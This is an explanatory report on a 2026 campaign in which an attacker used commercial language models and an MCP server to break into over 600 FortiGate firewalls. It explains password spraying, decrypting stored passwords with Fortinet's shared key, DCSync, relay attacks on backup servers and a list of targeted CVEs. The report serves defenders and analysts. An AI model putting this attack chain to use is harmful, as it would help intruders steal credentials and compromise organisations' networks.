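# The AI-assisted breach of more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, January to February 2026

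## The firewalls, the campaign and who reported it

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. Fortinet, an American security company, makes the FortiGate, a device that sits between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon disclosed the campaign on 20 February and saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software. The attacker got in through login pages that were open to the whole internet and protected only by a weak or reused password. The main source is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, which CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, wrote for the blog of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker,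 who may be one person or a small group.

Break-ins through weak passwords are routine, but this campaign drew attention because of what Amazon concluded about its scale. Moses wrote that AI had let the attacker reach a scale that would previously have required "a significantly larger and more skilled team". CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, made much the same argument on LinkedIn. Both men claimed that AI gave the attacker uplift, meaning that the attacker achieved more with AI than they would have without it, and this is much harder to establish than the break-ins themselves.

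### What a FortiGate does and what it stores

A firewall passes or blocks network traffic according to rules that its administrators set. Many FortiGates also serve as the organisation's gateway for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets a remote user work as if inside the organisation's network. CyberInsider noted that FortiGate users include businesses, telecom providers, industrial firms and managed service providers, which run computer systems for other organisations.

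A VPN gateway has to be reachable from the internet because employees connect to it from home or on the road. The management interface, the login page from which administrators control the firewall, doesn't have to be, since they can reach it from inside the network or through a separate protected connection. Anyone who gets in with full rights can read and change everything on the device, and Amazon advises keeping the interface off the internet.

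Some organisations most likely leave their firewall login pages open to the internet for convenience. A managed service provider may look after firewalls in dozens of offices that its staff never visit, and a login page that works from anywhere is the easiest to set up. AWS found groups of breached firewalls with neighbouring internet addresses, or with the same unusual port number for the management interface (a port is a numbered channel on which a device accepts connections). Moses took these groups to be the customers of managed service providers or the networks of large organisations. He did not break down the owners' reasons for exposing their login pages, so convenience is an inference from how such firms work.

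Once logged in, the attacker went for the configuration file, the exportable record of a firewall's settings. Administrators export it for good reasons, for instance to restore a device after a failure. For a thief it is both a set of keys and a map. AWS listed what a FortiGate's file holds:

- the names and passwords of VPN users, with the passwords in recoverable form;
- the credentials of the firewall's administrators;
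- the layout of the network and the routes that traffic takes through it;
- the firewall's rules, from which a reader can work out how the organisation has arranged its internal systems;
- the settings for permanent encrypted links to other sites.

These passwords were recoverable because the firewall stores them in an encrypted form that someone with the right key can turn back into readable text, and the attacker had scripts for doing so. With a working VPN password, the attacker could connect to the victim's network as an ordinary employee does. CyberInsider also listed among the stolen data the account a firewall uses to look up users in the organisation's central directory. The password for that account also works on the internal network. Closing the login page afterwards does not undo the theft, because the attacker's copy stays useful until the organisation has changed every password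 in it.

### Passwords, Windows networks and AI tools

The attacker got in by password spraying, which means trying a short list of likely or leaked passwords against very many accounts or devices. AWS described this method without using the term, reporting automated scans for management interfaces followed by login attempts with commonly reused credentials. Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* called the attempts "brute-force", which usually means trying a great many passwords against a single account. A rule that locks an account after several wrong guesses will stop brute force but may miss an attacker who tries two or three passwords on each device and moves on.

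Spraying works against single-factor authentication, where a login needs only a password, as it did on the firewalls in this campaign. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof, such as a code or a hardware key, so guessing the password is not enough.

Most organisations of any size run a Windows network behind the firewall and manage its accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory. The servers that run Active Directory, called domain controllers, store a password hash, or scrambled form of the password, for every account. An attacker can sometimes crack a hash by testing guesses until one produces the same hash, and can sometimes present the hash itself to a Windows network in place of the password. An intruder who copies all the hashes from a domain controller can therefore pose as almost anyone in the organisation. AWS reported that the attacker copied the full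 set in several of the networks behind the breached firewalls.

The AI services were large language models, systems such as Claude or DeepSeek that produce text and code on request. A person can use one as an assistant, asking for a script or a plan and then running the result by hand. An AI agent is a language model set up to run tools itself and act on the results with little human input. Agents usually connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to tools and data. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, introduced MCP, and every major AI development platform now supports it, according to Help Net Security's *Team Cymru Pure Signal MCP Server enables AI agents to access threat* (2026). An MCP server is a program that sits between the model and the tools or data. In this campaign, according to Computing, an MCP server took in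 what the attacker had learned about a network, passed it to language models and fed their answers back into the operation. Defenders also use MCP. Team Cymru, a company that sells data on internet traffic and malicious infrastructure, released an MCP server in April 2026 so that its customers' AI agents could query that data.

Any judgment of uplift depends heavily on how much of the campaign was AI assistance and how much AI agents carried out themselves. Most of what Moses described is assistance. The attacker had models write tools, plans and commands, then struggled when conditions differed from the plan.

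### The order of disclosure

Amazon published Moses's report on Friday 20 February 2026, two days after the last activity it had dated. The report gave the dates, the number of firewalls, the weakness, a profile of the attacker and two internet addresses the attacker had used. Moses's team had come across a server where the attacker had left tools, plans and victims' data open to anyone. Amazon does not make the firewalls, and it said its own cloud infrastructure was not involved. It passed technical details to partners so that organisations in several countries could act on them, but it did not publicly name any victim.

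Bloomberg brought the news to a general audience the same day, in a story timestamped 7:28 p.m. UTC on Bloomberg Law, *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) republished the full text, which follows Amazon's findings closely and contains no separate evidence for them. It also compares the breach with a case Anthropic had disclosed the year before, in which a hacker used Anthropic's technology in a scheme affecting at least 17 organisations. Fortinet had not answered CRN's request for comment when CRN published its story.

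On 21 February the security research blog Cyber and Ramen published its own analysis of the attacker's files. It named the AI services and described the attacker's custom software, including the MCP server. It also moved the start of the campaign back to December 2025, when the attacker was still experimenting, as Cimpanu (2026) reported two days later in *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices*. Press accounts are confused about who did the analysis. CyberInsider credited an independent Japanese researcher in one paragraph and the security company Hunt.io in another.

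Amazon and Cyber and Ramen do not necessarily contradict each other on the start date. Moses dated the campaign from 11 January to 18 February, and the list of technical traces at the end of his report gives the same dates for the first and last sightings of both of the attacker's addresses. The dates may therefore mark the period in which Amazon could see those machines in use, with a period of rehearsal before it. The two accounts also share some evidence, because the open server that Cyber and Ramen examined had one of the two addresses on Amazon's list. Their agreement therefore shows that both interpreted the attacker's files in the same way, but it is weaker evidence that the files were accurate.

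For *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, Team Cymru checked an address that Amazon had shared against its own records of internet scans and traffic. The machine at that address had been running CyberStrikeAI, an openly available tool that links language models to hacking software, and had exchanged traffic with a FortiGate. The post is undated, but its observations end on 26 February and the Russian technology magazine Xakep covered it on 5 March in *ИИ-инструмент для пентеста CyberStrikeAI уже используется хакерами* (2026), so it appeared in that week. Because the finding comes from network data, it is the only early addition that did not depend on the contents of the open server.

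### Amazon's profile of the attacker

Moses's judgement that the attacker speaks Russian is the firmest part of the profile. It rests on extensive working notes in Russian. The notes are unlikely to have been planted to mislead investigators, because they were on the attacker's own server, next to passwords and plans that no one would choose to publish. Language models wrote some of the text, but that weakens the inference only a little, because a model normally answers in the language of the request. The notes don't establish the attacker's nationality or whereabouts, and Moses didn't claim to know either.

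The report is less consistent about motive. Its opening describes the attacker as financially motivated without qualification, but its closing assessment says "suspected". It cites the widespread, indiscriminate targeting and the unsophisticated methods, both of which are indirect evidence. A spy usually wants particular organisations, whereas this attacker broke into any firewall it could, regardless of industry, and left when a network proved difficult. Better evidence, reported elsewhere in the document, is that the attacker went after the backup servers inside some networks. Criminals often do this before they deploy ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because a victim with intact backups has much less reason to pay.

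Even so, AWS described no ransomware, no ransom demand and no sale of stolen data. Cimpanu reported a competing theory, popular among security professionals at the time, that the attacker was an initial access broker, someone who breaks into company networks and sells the access to other criminals. He thought this was a fair opinion given the available evidence. Either ransomware or selling access would explain the indiscriminate targeting, and the aim of both would be money. A financial motive remains a reasonable guess, since Amazon saw only the preparatory stages of the operation. Bloomberg's story left out Amazon's qualification and reported the company as saying that the breaches were financially motivated.

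The estimate of size, "a financially motivated individual or small group", has the thinnest support and probably matters most. Moses wrote that the number and variety of custom tools on the server would ordinarily point to a well-resourced development team, but the code bore marks of AI authorship, and he concluded that one person or very few people had generated all of it. Those marks are good evidence that a language model wrote the code, but they don't show how many people were instructing it. Cyber and Ramen also concluded that there was one operator, qualified with a bracketed "likely", in a passage that Cimpanu quoted. If five people did the work instead of one, each of them did less, and AI explains less of what they achieved.

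Moses wrote that the attacker "is not known to be associated with" any state-sponsored hacking group, which does not rule out a link. The rest of the profile also suggests that the attacker was not state-backed. State groups tend to be skilled and persistent, while Amazon rated this attacker's own ability as low to medium, in part because so many attempts against well-maintained systems failed. Team Cymru's assessment that the Chinese developer of CyberStrikeAI has some ties to the Chinese government does not suggest otherwise, since anyone can download the tool.

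Amazon said the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers, one as the main assistant and another for extra help inside particular networks, but did not name them. The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says* noted the omission. The names Claude and DeepSeek come from Cyber and Ramen and from a second group of researchers, Ctrl-Alt-Int3l, both of whom Cimpanu credited. According to Computing, the files on the open server included folders labelled "claude", with the model's outputs and the attacker's requests, and logs that pointed to DeepSeek. In March, The Hacker News (2026) wrongly implied that Amazon had identified the two services.

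## How many firewalls were breached, and how anyone knows

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from files on the attacker's open server. *Computing* reported 1,402 files in 139 directories. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) placed the server in Switzerland, but people often rent servers abroad, so its location doesn't indicate where the attacker lives.

### What the server held and who found it

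The files included stolen firewall configurations, maps of victims' Active Directory accounts, dumps of passwords and hashes, exploit code, and vulnerability scan results. The attacker had also left attack plans written by language models, the source code of custom tools, and saved sessions with the AI services.

AWS said that Amazon's threat intelligence staff, during routine work, identified a machine that hosted malicious tools and then found the other files on the same infrastructure. It did not say when this happened.

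Xakep's *Злоумышленник взломал более 600 брандмауэров Fortinet с помощью ИИ* (2026) says the blog Cyber and Ramen also reported finding the server. Black & White Path's *Hackers Pipeline FortiGate Attacks with DeepSeek and Claude; OpenClaw Compromises 30,000 Instances* dates that discovery to early February 2026 and says Hunt.io had classified the machine as an active server for controlling attacks. Hunt.io scans the internet for open directories and keeps copies of what it finds. Its involvement probably explains why CyberInsider credited the analysis in two different ways.

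Xakep described the blog's author as a single security researcher, while Computing wrote of "researchers". A single author seems more likely, since Xakep was relaying the author's own account of the find. None of these accounts names the author, and the blog's figures below are taken from trade press reports. If the author worked from Hunt.io's copy of the server, the blog and Hunt.io are one source.

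Amazon did not specify which of its two listed addresses held the files, but the shared address and closely matching contents make it almost certain that Cyber and Ramen studied the same machine as Amazon.

Investigators often learn about attackers from servers the attackers left exposed. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) drew on another attacker's open server, which held more than 13,000 files. According to SC Media's *FortiBleed campaign steals 110M credentials from FortiGate targets*, an exposed directory also led a researcher to FortiBleed. That was a different campaign, and its count of 86,644 FortiGates is separate from the figures here.

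Files like these are good evidence of what an attacker tried to do, because the attacker wrote them for private use and they record failures as well as successes. The attacker's final assessment of one victim, for example, described the most important systems as "well-protected". The files are weaker evidence for totals, which depend on how accurately the attacker's software counted. AWS found that the attacker's reconnaissance tool, which a language model had largely written, failed in unusual conditions. If the other tools were no better, a log could list the same target twice or record a failed connection as a success.

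### Devices, organisations and countries

Amazon's figure of more than 600 is a count of devices, but AWS did not explain how it reached that number. Its analysts could have counted the configuration files on the server, the successful logins in the attacker's records, or the firewalls that exchanged suspicious traffic with the attacker's machines, and each method would probably give a different total. The files seem to have been at least part of the basis, because AWS attributed its account of what happened inside victims' networks to "our analysis of public sources", which fits a publicly accessible server better than an inspection of the victims' own systems.

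Nobody has published the number of organisations affected. It is probably below 600, because Amazon saw signs that the attacker had reached several firewalls belonging to the same owner. But a service provider's firewall can protect more than one customer, which would raise the number.

The firewalls were in more than 55 countries, though The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026) and others reported the figure as 55. AWS listed concentrations in South Asia, Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa and Northern Europe, but gave no numbers for any of them. Without those numbers and a count of the FortiGates with exposed login pages in each region, a reader can't tell whether the attacker favoured these regions or simply found more exposed login pages there.

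Far fewer victims suffered a deep intrusion. AWS wrote that the attacker had compromised the Active Directory systems of "multiple organizations", but gave no number. Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide*, which cites both Amazon and Cyber and Ramen, listed three confirmed compromises: a telecom company in Turkey, an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region and a media company in Asia. There may have been more, but nothing published indicates that the attacker took control of 600 internal networks.

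A fourth quantity comes from a log on the open server. According to CyberInsider, one deployment of the attacker's software processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. The software, which the attacker called CHECKER2, connected to many VPNs in parallel and scanned the networks behind them.

| Quantity | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls broken into | More than 600, in more than 55 countries | AWS |
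| Organisations affected | None | |
| Targets processed by one deployment of the attacker's software | 2,516, in 106 countries | CyberInsider |
| Internal networks entered in depth | "Multiple"; three identified by industry | AWS; Ampcus Cyber |

Amazon's dates, 11 January to 18 February, cover 39 days if both ends count. Six hundred firewalls in 39 days is an average of about 15 a day, or one every hour and a half. The real pace was probably uneven, since automated scans tend to produce results in bursts. A script can log in to firewalls unattended, so this rate is weak evidence of how many networks the attacker could work through by hand.

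The rate also depends on the start date. If some of the 600 break-ins happened while the attacker was still experimenting in December 2025, the average is lower. Over the 80 days from 1 December to 18 February, it would be between seven and eight a day.

### Why 600 out of 2,516 is not a success rate

Dividing 600 by 2,516 gives 24%, but this is the attacker's success rate only if the 2,516 are the firewalls the attacker tried to log in to and the 600 are the ones among them that the attacker got into.

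According to CyberInsider, each run in the log started from a FortiGate configuration file, tried to connect to the VPN, mapped the internal network and sent the results to a language model for analysis. The attacker normally obtained a configuration file by first logging in to the firewall. The log therefore seems to start after the break-in, which is what Amazon counted. Calculating how often the logins succeeded would require the number of login pages the attacker tried, which neither Amazon nor the trade press gives.

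Investigators had the data to calculate a success rate for an unrelated attack in autumn 2026. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* reported findings by the security company Dream Research, whose investigators could follow the attackers from start to finish. The attackers scanned roughly 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240 that looked vulnerable and broke into 24 of them. That is 10% of the firewalls they selected and about 0.13% of those they scanned. Both percentages are meaningful because each group is part of the one before it, but they differ by a factor of about 80, so readers need to know what counted as an attempt to interpret a success rate.

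There are several ways in which Amazon's 600 and the log's 2,516 could both be correct:

- Amazon may have counted only the firewalls it could confirm, while the attacker held configurations from many more.
- The attacker may have obtained some configurations before 11 January or from other criminals, in which case they would fall outside Amazon's count.
- The log may count VPN addresses or repeated runs instead of separate firewalls. It would then need to contain about four entries for each firewall Amazon counted.
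- The list may have included firewalls that the attacker had not yet entered. Computing and Williams both called the entries "potential" targets.

The last of these readings is hard to reconcile with CyberInsider's account, which also refers to "thousands of stolen configurations". The 24% could be close to a success rate only on this reading, and only if all 600 firewalls came from that one list.

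The server held 1,402 files in total, including scripts, notes and scan results, so it could have held 600 separate configuration files but not 2,516. If the attacker did have that many, they must have packed them into archives, combined them in larger files or kept some elsewhere, possibly on the second machine that Amazon listed.

The log may already have reached 2,516 when it was discovered in early February, about two weeks before the campaign ended. If so, a longer period of recording can't explain why its total is so much higher than Amazon's, because at the average pace implied by Amazon's figures, the attacker would have broken into only about 400 firewalls by 5 February. Earlier thefts, outside sources or repeated entries would be more likely explanations.

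The country figures do not show whether Amazon's firewalls all came from the target list in the log. Amazon counted roughly half as many countries as the log, and a quarter as many firewalls as the log has targets. A smaller set drawn from the same list could easily produce this pattern, because countries with only one or two entries would drop out first. Two lists that only partly overlap could also produce it.

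The safest reading is that the attacker broke into at least 600 firewalls and may have held configurations from considerably more. The figure of 2,516 is the number of items in a work queue that the attacker's software processed. It may be close to the number of firewalls whose configurations the attacker held, but nobody has shown this.

### Errors in the coverage

Several accounts confused these quantities. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported the 2,516 targets as 2,516 organisations. It also thought that flaws in the firewalls' software were the likely way in, although Amazon had seen no sign of this. VPN Central's *AI-Powered Attacks Hit FortiGate VPNs Using DeepSeek and Claude Automation* wrote that a single operator "controls thousands" of devices. Cyber Security News wrote more carefully that the attacker's software had "processed" over 2,500 devices, but it still assumed that each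 log entry was a separate device. A target counts as processed even if the attempt to connect to it failed, so the log cannot show how many networks the attacker controlled.

Intelligibberish's *A Low-Skill Hacker Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in 5 Weeks* (2026) made a similar change to Amazon's figure, turning 600 firewalls into 600 organisations. Its headline also included the claim that Amazon "watched the whole thing", which AWS did not say. AWS described finding files that the attacker had left behind and reconstructing the methods from them. Amazon may have seen the end of the campaign as it happened, since it recorded activity from the attacker's machines until two days before it published, but this does not support the headline's implication that Amazon watched 600 break-ins and let them continue.

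Nothing in AWS's account describes a model choosing the passwords to try on the login pages, so it is also a mistake to say that AI guessed or cracked them. Williams quoted Rik Turner, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said generative AI was handy for brute-force attacks because it speeds up changing a single digit in a guess. Ordinary programs have done this for decades, and much faster than a language model could. TechRadar's *Russian hacker uses multiple AI tools to break hundreds of firewalls* describes the attacker trying "countless combinations", but Amazon did not publish the number of guesses, and a short list would have been enough for passwords this weak.

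Language models did help with passwords once the attacker was inside a firewall. They helped write the scripts that decrypted passwords stored in stolen configurations, and Xakep reported that an AI agent sometimes ran a standard password-cracking program. Nick Harris, chief information security officer at Assured, told Williams that "clickbait" had made AI look like part of the attack path when it had made the process more efficient. His description fits the logins but understates the later stages, where models also planned attacks on particular networks.

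The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI, and it lists this campaign twice, once as *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Breach 600+ Firewalls Globally in Five Weeks* (2026) and once as *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026). Anyone who measures the growth of AI-assisted attacks by counting entries will count this campaign twice.

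The AI-generated summary in the first of the two entries also refers to "widespread security and economic harm". The attacker did harm security by stealing working passwords from perhaps hundreds of organisations, but the economic harm is an assumption. Tech Jack Solutions even listed the encryption of victims' data among the attacker's techniques. Amazon reported neither encrypted data nor financial losses. Because Amazon named no victims, outsiders cannot ask the affected organisations what the break-ins cost them or whether another criminal later used the stolen passwords.

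## How the attacker moved from a login page to the backup servers

The attacker moved through a victim's systems mostly by logging in, using passwords or addresses obtained at each stage to reach the next. Attempts to exploit software flaws played a small part and usually failed. The full route ran from a scan of the internet, through the firewall and VPN, to the domain controllers and backup servers. Only some intrusions are known to have gone that far.

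### Finding the firewalls and logging in

According to AWS, the attacker's tools scanned the internet for FortiGate management interfaces on four ports. One was the standard port for encrypted web pages and the other three are common alternatives, so moving the login page to one of those three did not hide it. The scan produced a list of addresses where a FortiGate would accept a login attempt.

The address Black & White Path gives for the open server is the one AWS linked to the scanning. The attacker therefore seems to have kept stolen data on the same machine that scanned the internet, where anyone who traced the scans might find it.

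The tools then tried commonly reused passwords on the login pages. A correct guess logged the attacker in as one of the firewall's administrators. Even an account with read-only rights was enough for the next stage, which was to copy the configuration file.

The best-documented case is that of the industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. According to CyberInsider, the attacker used a read-only administrator account called "Technical_support" to download the full configuration of the company's FortiGate-40F firewall. No published report explains how the attacker got the password. The name suggests that the company or a service provider set up the account for support staff. Several people often share such accounts, so the passwords tend to stay simple and unchanged.

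Read-only access, perhaps meant as a precaution, would have stopped the attacker from changing the firewall, but it did not protect the passwords stored there. The attacker may have had more rights on other firewalls. Black & White Path refers to an operation that directly modified FortiGate configurations in several countries, but its article gives no example and condenses other people's research.

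### Reading the passwords in the configuration file

Black & White Path reported that the gas company's file contained 50 VPN user accounts, the VPN settings and the layout of the internal network's segments. It also held the login the firewall used to look up users in the company's central directory. The attacker still had to decrypt the passwords.

CyberInsider reported that the attacker probably did this with two scripts connected to CVE-2019-6693, the public identifier for a flaw in Fortinet's software registered in 2019. The attacker had started with an account that could only read a firewall's settings, and now had valid Active Directory logins for the company's Windows network. The attacker had not yet needed to access a computer inside that network.

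Fortinet built a single encryption key into its software and used it for every customer, so anyone who learned the key could decrypt the passwords stored in any configuration file. Fortinet's advisory, *Hardcoded symmetric key in fips.c*, lists the affected versions of FortiOS, the firewall's operating system, as 6.2.0, 6.0.0 to 6.0.6, and 5.6.10 and below. In it, Fortinet warned customers to treat the encrypted data in an exposed file as "easy to decrypt".

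Later versions kept the shared key but let administrators set their own. Fortinet left this option off by default, so an organisation could install every update and still have its passwords encrypted with the shared key.

Austria's national computer emergency response team, CERT.at, confirmed this in January 2026, during the campaign. It had obtained a different, unidentified attacker's toolkit, which included the default key. CERT.at's *Threat actors use FortiCloud SSO bypass to collect LDAP connection passwords* (2026) reports that the key worked on a fresh installation of version 7.6.5. At least two attackers were therefore decrypting FortiGate files in the same weeks, and the key had evidently stopped being secret long before.

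The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had also warned about CVE-2019-6693, announcing on 25 June 2025 that it had added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using (CISA, 2025). The entry *CVE-2019-6693* in NIST's vulnerability database lists 16 July 2025 as the deadline for dealing with it, about six months before the campaign began.

AWS wrote that the files held VPN users' passwords in recoverable form, but in its own tests, CERT.at could not recover the passwords of ordinary users whose accounts exist only on the firewall. CERT.at's understanding was that the firewall has to send its directory password to another system, so it must be able to turn the stored password back into readable text. The firewall only has to check these users' passwords, so it can store them in a form that nobody can reverse.

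Differences in software version probably explain much of the disagreement. Fortinet stated that on the older versions the flaw affected every encrypted credential except the administrator's password, but AWS did not say which versions the breached firewalls were running. On a current version, the attacker would most likely have obtained the credentials for the firewall's directory account. That account is also the most likely source of the gas company's Active Directory logins, although CyberInsider did not specify which of the stored passwords worked.

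### Whether the attacker exploited a vulnerability

AWS wrote in its report, "No exploitation of FortiGate vulnerabilities was observed." This is narrower than the claim, repeated in many accounts of the campaign, that the attacker exploited no vulnerability. AWS's statement is well supported for the initial access, since the attacker's tools were built to guess passwords and weak passwords were enough to get in.

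Whether the attacker exploited the firewall is less clear for the step after entry. Amazon knew of the attacker's decryption scripts and evidently did not count using them as exploiting the firewall. There is some logic in that, because the attacker decrypted the passwords on their own computer, from a file they had already taken. The firewall was not involved in the decryption and could not have recorded it.

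Fortinet now disputes that the shared key is a vulnerability. It treated the key as one in 2019, when it issued an advisory and credited the people who had reported it. In February 2026 the weakness received a second identifier, covering versions up to 7.6.6. NIST's *CVE-2026-25815* (2026) marks it as disputed and records Fortinet's position that there is no vulnerability because customers "are supposed to enable" their own key. But the entry adds that this option is not the default because it can disrupt how the firewalls work.

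Fortinet's advisory gives that reply some support. In it, Fortinet warned that setting a private key could cause errors on firewalls that are centrally managed or run in linked pairs, though it added that later versions had fixed the problem. Managed service providers run many firewalls this way, so some may have had a practical reason to leave the default key in place. Amazon found groups of neighbouring firewalls, which suggest that the providers' customers were among the victims.

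SentinelOne's *FortiGate Edge Intrusions* describes other attackers who broke into FortiGate firewalls that winter through flaws in the login software, so Amazon's sentence does not apply to every FortiGate break-in of the period. Two of those flaws let an intruder forge the proof of identity that the firewall accepts from a single sign-on service, and a third let an intruder log in to someone else's firewall from their own Fortinet cloud account. An owner who finds traces of a break-in from January 2026 therefore cannot assume that a weak password was the cause.

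### From the VPN to the domain controllers

Once connected to the victim's VPN, the attacker could reach the computers behind the firewall but did not yet know where the file servers, storage devices and domain controllers were.

The attacker mapped the internal networks with a custom reconnaissance program, largely written by AI. According to AWS, the program first read the VPN's routing table, which lists the internal networks that the connection can reach, and sorted those networks by size. It then used an open-source scanner to find running services, identified domain controllers and machines that share files over Windows networking, and checked the web services it found for known flaws. It produced a ranked list of targets. CyberInsider reported that the attacker also used BloodHound, a tool that charts the accounts and permissions in Active Directory and shows which accounts lead to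 control of the whole network.

How far the attacker could go from here depended largely on whose password the firewall had stored. Two cases that SentinelOne investigated in early 2026 illustrate this, though the company saw no sign that the attacker in Amazon's report was behind either. In one, an intruder created an account on a FortiGate and within 10 minutes was logging in to several of the organisation's servers as the built-in domain administrator, the most powerful kind of account on a Windows network. The intruder had probably taken the password from the firewall's configuration.

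In the other case, the stolen login belonged to a service account, which software uses instead of a person. The intruder used it to enrol two of their own computers in the organisation's Windows domain. By default, Windows lets an ordinary account enrol up to ten computers, so even a login with no administrative rights can give an intruder a foothold. This intruder, however, then set off alarms by scanning the network.

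*FortiNet SSO Vulnerability CVE-2025-59718 and CVE-2025-59719 Leading to Full System Compromise*, an investigation by the Swedish security company Truesec, describes an intruder who deployed ransomware using only the valid VPN accounts and the domain administrator's account in a firewall's configuration. That intruder entered the firewall through a software flaw, but after obtaining the configuration file used the same method as the attacker Amazon described.

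### What copying the password database means

The attacker's notes describe a plan to take password hashes from domain controllers using a technique called DCSync. Most organisations have more than one domain controller, and the controllers keep the same list of accounts and passwords by copying changes to one another, a process called replication. In a DCSync attack, the attacker's program imitates a domain controller and requests data, including the hashes, from a real one. The real controller sends the data if the account making the request has replication rights.

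DCSync does not exploit a software flaw, so there is nothing to patch. *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises*, a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, says that organisations cannot eliminate the risk because Active Directory needs some accounts to have replication rights. By default, the top administrator groups have those rights, so the attacker needed control of a very powerful account before the technique would work.

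According to AWS, the attacker had the domain administrator's password in plain text in at least one network. AWS could not tell whether the organisation had reused that password in the firewall's configuration or the password was weak enough to guess.

The full database is useful even to an attacker who already controls a domain administrator's account. The organisation can take that account back by changing one password, but the attacker can use the database to return as any other user. The Australian Signals Directorate explains that long, unpredictable passwords do not help much if the network still accepts the older NTLM login method, because a stolen hash then works without cracking.

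The database also contains the hash of an account called KRBTGT. Windows uses this hash to sign the digital tickets that users receive when they log in, so an attacker who has it can forge tickets. For these reasons, the Australian guide describes a successful DCSync as a complete compromise of the domain. Undoing it requires resetting the password of every user and computer, and resetting the KRBTGT password twice.

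The notes show only a plan, but AWS confirmed that the attacker obtained complete databases. Taking them did not require much skill, because the process is routine once someone has a domain administrator's password. Mimikatz, a free tool that the attacker planned to use, has the DCSync technique built in. MITRE ATT&CK's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists groups that have used DCSync, from the extortion gang LAPSUS$ to APT29, the group behind the SolarWinds espionage campaign.

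### Spreading out and trying for the backups

After taking a domain's hashes, the attacker tried to reach more of its machines. AWS listed three methods:

- presenting stolen hashes or login tickets to other computers in place of passwords;
- relaying logins, in which the attacker tricks one computer into starting to log in and passes the attempt on to another computer, which then lets the attacker in;
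- running commands remotely on Windows machines.

At the gas company, according to Black & White Path, the attacker used relaying to target QNAP storage devices and Veeam backup servers. Those machines did not require signing, a setting that makes computers verify who sent each message and so blocks this kind of relay. No published account reports whether the attempt worked, and none reports that the attacker took the password database there. Only the valid logins and the exploration of the network that followed are firmly documented.

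Veeam Backup & Replication is a widely used product that copies an organisation's servers so that staff can restore them after a failure. To copy a server, the software needs a highly privileged account on it, so a backup server tends to hold the passwords for these accounts. The attacker had several tools for extracting the passwords, as well as exploits for known flaws in Veeam.

Backup copies can be as valuable as the passwords. A backup of a domain controller includes its database of password hashes, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that backups may be easier to access than the controllers. An attacker who failed to take the hashes directly from a controller might still get them from a backup.

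Ransomware crews have another reason to target backups, because a victim who can restore the files has little need to pay. Computer Weekly's *Data resilience critical as ransomware attacks target backups* cites Veeam research in which 89% of ransomware attacks over the previous year targeted the victim's backup repository. Veeam sells backup software, so it benefits from a high figure. Even if the true figure were considerably lower, an attempt on the backups would be a reason to suspect that the attacker was preparing to deploy ransomware.

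Rishi Kaushal, chief information officer at the security company Entrust, told Williams that ransomware groups also collect encrypted backups in the hope of decrypting them with future quantum computers. That motive seems a poor fit for this attacker, who kept moving on to whatever was easiest and apparently wanted money soon.

AWS reported that the attacker targeted the backup servers by trying to extract passwords and exploit flaws. It did not report that the attacker had planted malware on a backup server or deleted any backups. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* described the attacker as trying to "infect" backup systems, which sounds more destructive than the evidence allows.

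### Where the attacks failed

The attacker's notes and tools refer to published flaws in the products behind the firewalls. The identifiers below come from several reports, which mostly show that the attacker considered or tried exploiting a flaw, not that the exploit worked.

| Flaw | Product | What the reports establish |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-6693 | FortiGate configuration files | Probably used to read stored passwords (CyberInsider) |
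| CVE-2019-7192 | QNAP storage devices | Appears in the attacker's notes (AWS) |
| CVE-2023-27532 | Veeam backup servers | Appears in the attacker's notes (AWS) |
| CVE-2024-40711 | Veeam backup servers | Appears in the attacker's notes (AWS) |
| CVE-2025-33073 | Windows file sharing | Listed as a target (Ampcus Cyber) |
| CVE-2026-24061 | Possibly biometric devices | Listed as a possible target (Ampcus Cyber) |

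Only the first, which the attacker could use on a stolen file without a live target, is reported to have probably succeeded. AWS found that the attacker "largely failed" against running systems with anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to the notes, these attempts failed because the owner had patched the service, the port that the exploit needed was closed, or the flaw did not affect the target's operating system version.

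The first two reasons are defences that worked. Several of the flaws were years old by early 2026, so an organisation could be protected from them without installing updates unusually quickly. A closed port stopped the attacker even where the software behind it might have been vulnerable. The third reason is less clearly a defence. A newer operating system may reflect good maintenance, but some machines will have escaped only because they ran a different version from the one the exploit was written for.

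The attacker was already past the firewall of the confirmed victim whose main systems they called "well-protected", but still failed to break into those systems. According to the same note, there were "no vulnerable exploitation vectors", but the attacker could know only that they had found no way in with the tools they had. A language model may have written this assessment, since AWS found that the attacker also used AI to write reports on the operation. The assessment is good evidence that the attempts failed, but no substitute for an expert's inspection of the network.

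This record fits Amazon's low-to-medium rating of the attacker's skill. Amazon found that the attacker could run standard tools and automate routine work, but could not compile custom exploits, work out why an exploit had failed, or find another approach when the usual one did not work.

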